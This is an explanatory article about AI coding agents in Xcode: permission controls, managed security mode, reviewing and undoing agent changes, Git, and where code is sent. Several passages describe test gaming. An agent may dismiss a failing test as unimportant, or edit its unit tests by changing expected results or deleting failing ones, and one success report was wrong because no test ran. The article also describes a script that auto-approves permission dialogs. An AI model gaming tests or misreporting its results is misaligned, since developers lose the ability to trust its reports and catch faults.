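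Some developers also want to follow the agent's thinking as it works. A user in *Xcode 26.4* had been tracking the agent's progress by reading its thinking, which the new version put in a bubble. An Apple employee acknowledged that users couldn't open the bubble until the thinking was over. Users therefore couldn't use it to catch mistakes early.

Developers can also learn from the transcript. One member of Apple's panel keeps a second conversation open to ask about the new code while the first agent writes it. Another has the agent run a quiz show after a big change, with multiple-choice questions on how the code fits together. A developer who can't answer them probably isn't ready to maintain the code.

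### Permissions from February to Xcode 27

Developers can also control agents during a task through permissions. The first release candidate of Xcode 26.3 had a setting that lets agents run shell commands without asking, which AppleInsider's writer did not change. Rui Carmo, quoted by Tsai, thought Apple had added Claude and Codex "without the usual guardrails". The video lesson *Agentic Coding with Xcode* (2026), made with Xcode 26.4, shows settings for internet access and terminal commands. Its instructor hoped Xcode kept the commands secure but felt uneasy about letting an agent run them.

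The second release candidate, on 20 February, added "fine-grained control over what external agentic coding tools can do", according to Apple's release notes. When the final version came out, AppleInsider's *Xcode with vibecoding AI agents to help build apps is now available* reported that developers could limit what AI tools "can access, modify, or execute". For outside agents, these limits cover only what they do through Xcode, not what they do with their own tools.

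The Mac has its own protection for folders such as Desktop and Documents, where many people keep their projects. According to iClarified's *Apple Seeds Xcode 26.3 RC 2 With Claude 4.6 Support* (2026), if a developer denied Claude or Codex access to such a folder, the agent could not reach a project there until the developer changed the Mac's system settings or moved the project.

People also get tired of permission requests. In April, Saidi almost stopped using Xcode's tools with Claude Code because Xcode kept asking whether to allow the connection. Saidi recommends a script that looks for this dialog at the start of each session and clicks "Allow". The developer then no longer makes the decision, and the script might also approve another program that asks for access at that moment.

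Xcode 27 has a Permissions page with two lists, Allowed Commands and Allowed Tools. They include whatever the developer approved in earlier conversations, plus some commands Apple considers fairly safe. Developers can add terminal commands by hand and remove any entry. An Apple engineer warned in *Agentic Coding and Privacy* that agents lose much of their power if the developer blocks every command.

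In *Xcode 27 Beta 1*, a user of that beta describes removing Gemini's web tools from the list because the agent was downloading material to the Mac, then deleting everything else as a precaution. Afterward, the agent could no longer read the files in one project. The empty list may have been the cause, though the agent still worked in another project. There was no button to restore the original list, and the user couldn't remember everything on it.

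The same user found a file in which Apple tells Gemini to avoid simple terminal commands such as `ls`, which lists files, because the developer may have to approve every one. Apple is right to reduce these requests, because someone who has approved 30 harmless commands will probably not read the next one carefully.

Apple's newest control, managed security mode, limits the agent's access to files instead of asking about each command. The engineers called it an early preview in June. It should protect files elsewhere on the Mac even if a harmless-looking command does something unexpected. Such limits can also interfere with legitimate work. In *Xcode 27 disabling MCP server after startup*, a server that a user had added could write to its database inside the project and in the Mac's temporary folder, but not in the usual place for such files. That looks like a file restriction, though the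 user hadn't established the cause.

None of these controls fully covers the code the agent writes. The developer who started *Agentic Coding and Privacy* had read in Apple's privacy statement that agents were capable of "arbitrary code execution" and asked whether this was a back door into the Mac. The engineer explained that the phrase referred both to terminal commands, which Xcode can restrict, and to the project itself. An agent writes code and then runs it in tests, so the developer has to be willing to trust that code. Even if the developer refuses to let an agent use the terminal command for deleting files, a test for a Mac app could still delete a file with a line of Swift.

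The engineer advised developers to trust the sources the agent works from and not to give the app more privileges than it needs. Xcode also does not start an agent if Xcode itself is running with very high privileges.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before shell commands (February) | A terminal command the developer doesn't want | Harmful code that runs as part of a build or test |
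| Controls on outside agents (20 February) | Use of Xcode's tools without the developer's consent | Changes an outside agent makes with its own tools |
| Allowed Commands and Allowed Tools (Xcode 27) | Use of unlisted commands and tools without asking | Misuse of a command that is on the list |
| Managed security mode (Xcode 27, early preview) | Access to files outside the permitted area | Bad changes to the project itself |

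An agent that stays within its permissions can still delete a useful feature or get a calculation wrong, so the developer has to check its work.

### The mistakes Apple's engineers worry about

Someone at the June session asked the engineers which mistakes beginners would find hard to catch, and they first mentioned misunderstood assumptions. For example, the café filter that shows five-star cafés builds and looks right, and the agent's own tests will pass if they are based on the same misunderstanding.

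An agent may also write code that does what the developer asked but is hard to maintain. For example, it could copy the filtering code into the list, the map and the search screen. All three would work at first, but someone who later changed the filtering rule might update two and forget the third. The engineers added that agents sometimes miss parts of a project that are relevant to the task.

One developer was most nervous about "cheating", when an agent dismisses a failing test as unimportant. If the agent attributes the failure to the app's debug configuration, the developer can have it run the test on the release version.

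The engineers mainly recommend giving the agent more ways to find its own mistakes. Tests and strict types, which let the compiler reject more kinds of wrong code, give the agent feedback while it is still working. Catching every mistake is much harder by the time the developer sees a large change. The engineers also suggest telling the agent what the developer expects, so that it doesn't have to guess each time.

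An agent that can edit its unit tests could get past them by changing the expected result or deleting the test that fails. In that case, one engineer was too optimistic in saying that an agent that has to pass good unit tests before moving on "can't lie and cheat its way out". A report of success can also be wrong without any cheating, as Leth found with Claude Code when a mistyped name meant that no test had run.

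Tests and type checks do little to prevent code that is hard to maintain, since three copies of the same filter pass as easily as one. To avoid such code, the developer has to read what the agent writes or tell it in advance how to structure the code.

### After the agent has finished

Xcode shows the changes in the artifacts pane, with a comparison of the old and new versions of each file. If a line looks wrong, the developer can click the @ symbol next to it and write a comment, which Xcode sends to the agent with the file name and line number. For the café filter, a careful check might go like this:

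1. Look at the list of changed files before reading any of them. A filter should affect three or four, so a list of 15 needs an explanation.
2. Read the changes to existing tests first, in case the agent has made one easier to pass.
3. Read the new code next to the specification, and look for anything the specification didn't ask for.
4. Build the app and run the tests, including one with a five-star café that has no heart.
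5. Use the app: turn on the filter, search for a café, remove the last favorite, then close the app and open it again.

The last step matters because the agent's preview may show only one situation. In Apple's demonstration, Maxwell saw a good preview of the statistics on an iPhone, then ran the app in an iPad simulator, where the larger screen also showed the tables. His colleague Devin had an agent add labels for the screen reader VoiceOver, then turned VoiceOver on and listened to them. Reading the code would have shown that the labels existed, but not whether they made sense in order.

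Careful review is hard to keep up. Paul Haddad tried Xcode 26.3 on a test project in February and thought the agents were "pretty good". His main concern, apart from copyright, was that they made it too easy to trust the code. He began by reading it line by line, but after a few minutes he found it hard not to skim.

This is one person's impression, but it is worth taking seriously because most of the lines an agent writes are fine, so close reading rarely finds a problem. Staying attentive is harder when more code arrives at once, and in Troughton-Smith's half-hour Codex run, the agent changed every file.

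A developer who made twice as many changes would have twice as many faults to find, even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same. Many developers who have written about Xcode's agents also work alone, so they have no colleague who might catch what they miss.

Developers vary widely in how much they check the agents' work. Crosley, whose guide was last updated in late November, still reviews every interface change by eye and uses a hook that blocks edits to the project file. Troughton-Smith had stopped reading the code by the end of his first month with Codex and judged the apps by using them. That may be reasonable for a small game he designed himself, but it is riskier for an app that handles payments or converts customers' saved data, where a serious fault may not show on the screen.

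### Going back

A developer who doesn't like the result can click Undo Changes after the agent's response. To go back further, the developer can use the history Xcode keeps of each conversation, which lists their prompts beside a slider. Moving the slider up removes the changes from the latest prompts, one at a time, and Restore puts the project's files into the chosen state. Xcode keeps the later edits, so the developer can bring them back.

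These functions are apparently easy to overlook. At the June session, someone asked Apple for a button to undo an agent's changes, and an engineer replied that it already existed. The user in *Xcode 27 Beta 1* called going back "painful, slow, and expensive" because it meant telling the agent to undo its work. The engineers suggested asking the agent as one option, since it can remove one part of a change and keep another. But this uses tokens and the agent may get it wrong, so the history is the better choice when the developer just wants the old files back.

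The history works only if the project has a Git repository, the record of saved versions that Git keeps. Xcode offers to create one if it is missing, and selects the option by default for new projects. The engineers urged people who work alone to use Git too. For the café filter, the developer could save the current version and start a separate branch, a line of work that doesn't affect the main one:

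```
git add -A
git commit -m "Before favorites filter"
git switch -c favorites-filter
```

If the filter works, the developer merges the branch into the main version. If it doesn't, the saved version is still available, even after several conversations or a switch from Claude Agent to Claude Code.

Good commit messages also help. One engineer used the explanation stored with a change in Git to trace a bug to a wrong assumption made during unrelated work. Agents can read these messages too.

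Git and Xcode's history can restore a project's files, but they can't undo changes to data stored elsewhere. For example, an agent might change a database on a server, or a test version of the app might convert the saved favorites on the developer's phone. Developers need to back up such data separately before the task.

### Where the code goes

Claude Agent, Codex and Gemini have to send code to models on their providers' servers. Apple says the developer connects directly to the provider and that Apple never sees the code. However, if a developer reports a problem through Apple's Feedback Assistant, Apple receives whatever the report includes, as Gubarenko also notes.

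The provider's terms and the developer's account settings determine whether the provider may store the code or train models on it. The engineers advised checking both.

According to Apple's answers to developers in February, an agent works in the project's folder by default and can access every file there. Those files may include one with a server password. If the agent opens it, the contents go to the provider as part of the conversation. Even a command that only reads files can therefore expose private information, so it is safer to keep passwords out of the folder.

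Developers who can't send their code to an outside company can connect an agent that uses a model running on their own Mac. The engineers warned that such a model won't match the largest commercial ones and needs better tests and clearer limits to stay on task.

Companies can also make the decision for their employees. *Beyond Autocomplete*, a post by the IT services firm Infosys, recommends setting rules on code access, data storage, terminal commands and review before connecting an AI service to confidential code. Apple provides a setting that turns off Xcode's coding assistant on centrally managed Macs. An employee could still run Claude Code in a terminal, so a company that wants to keep its code private has to restrict outside agents separately.
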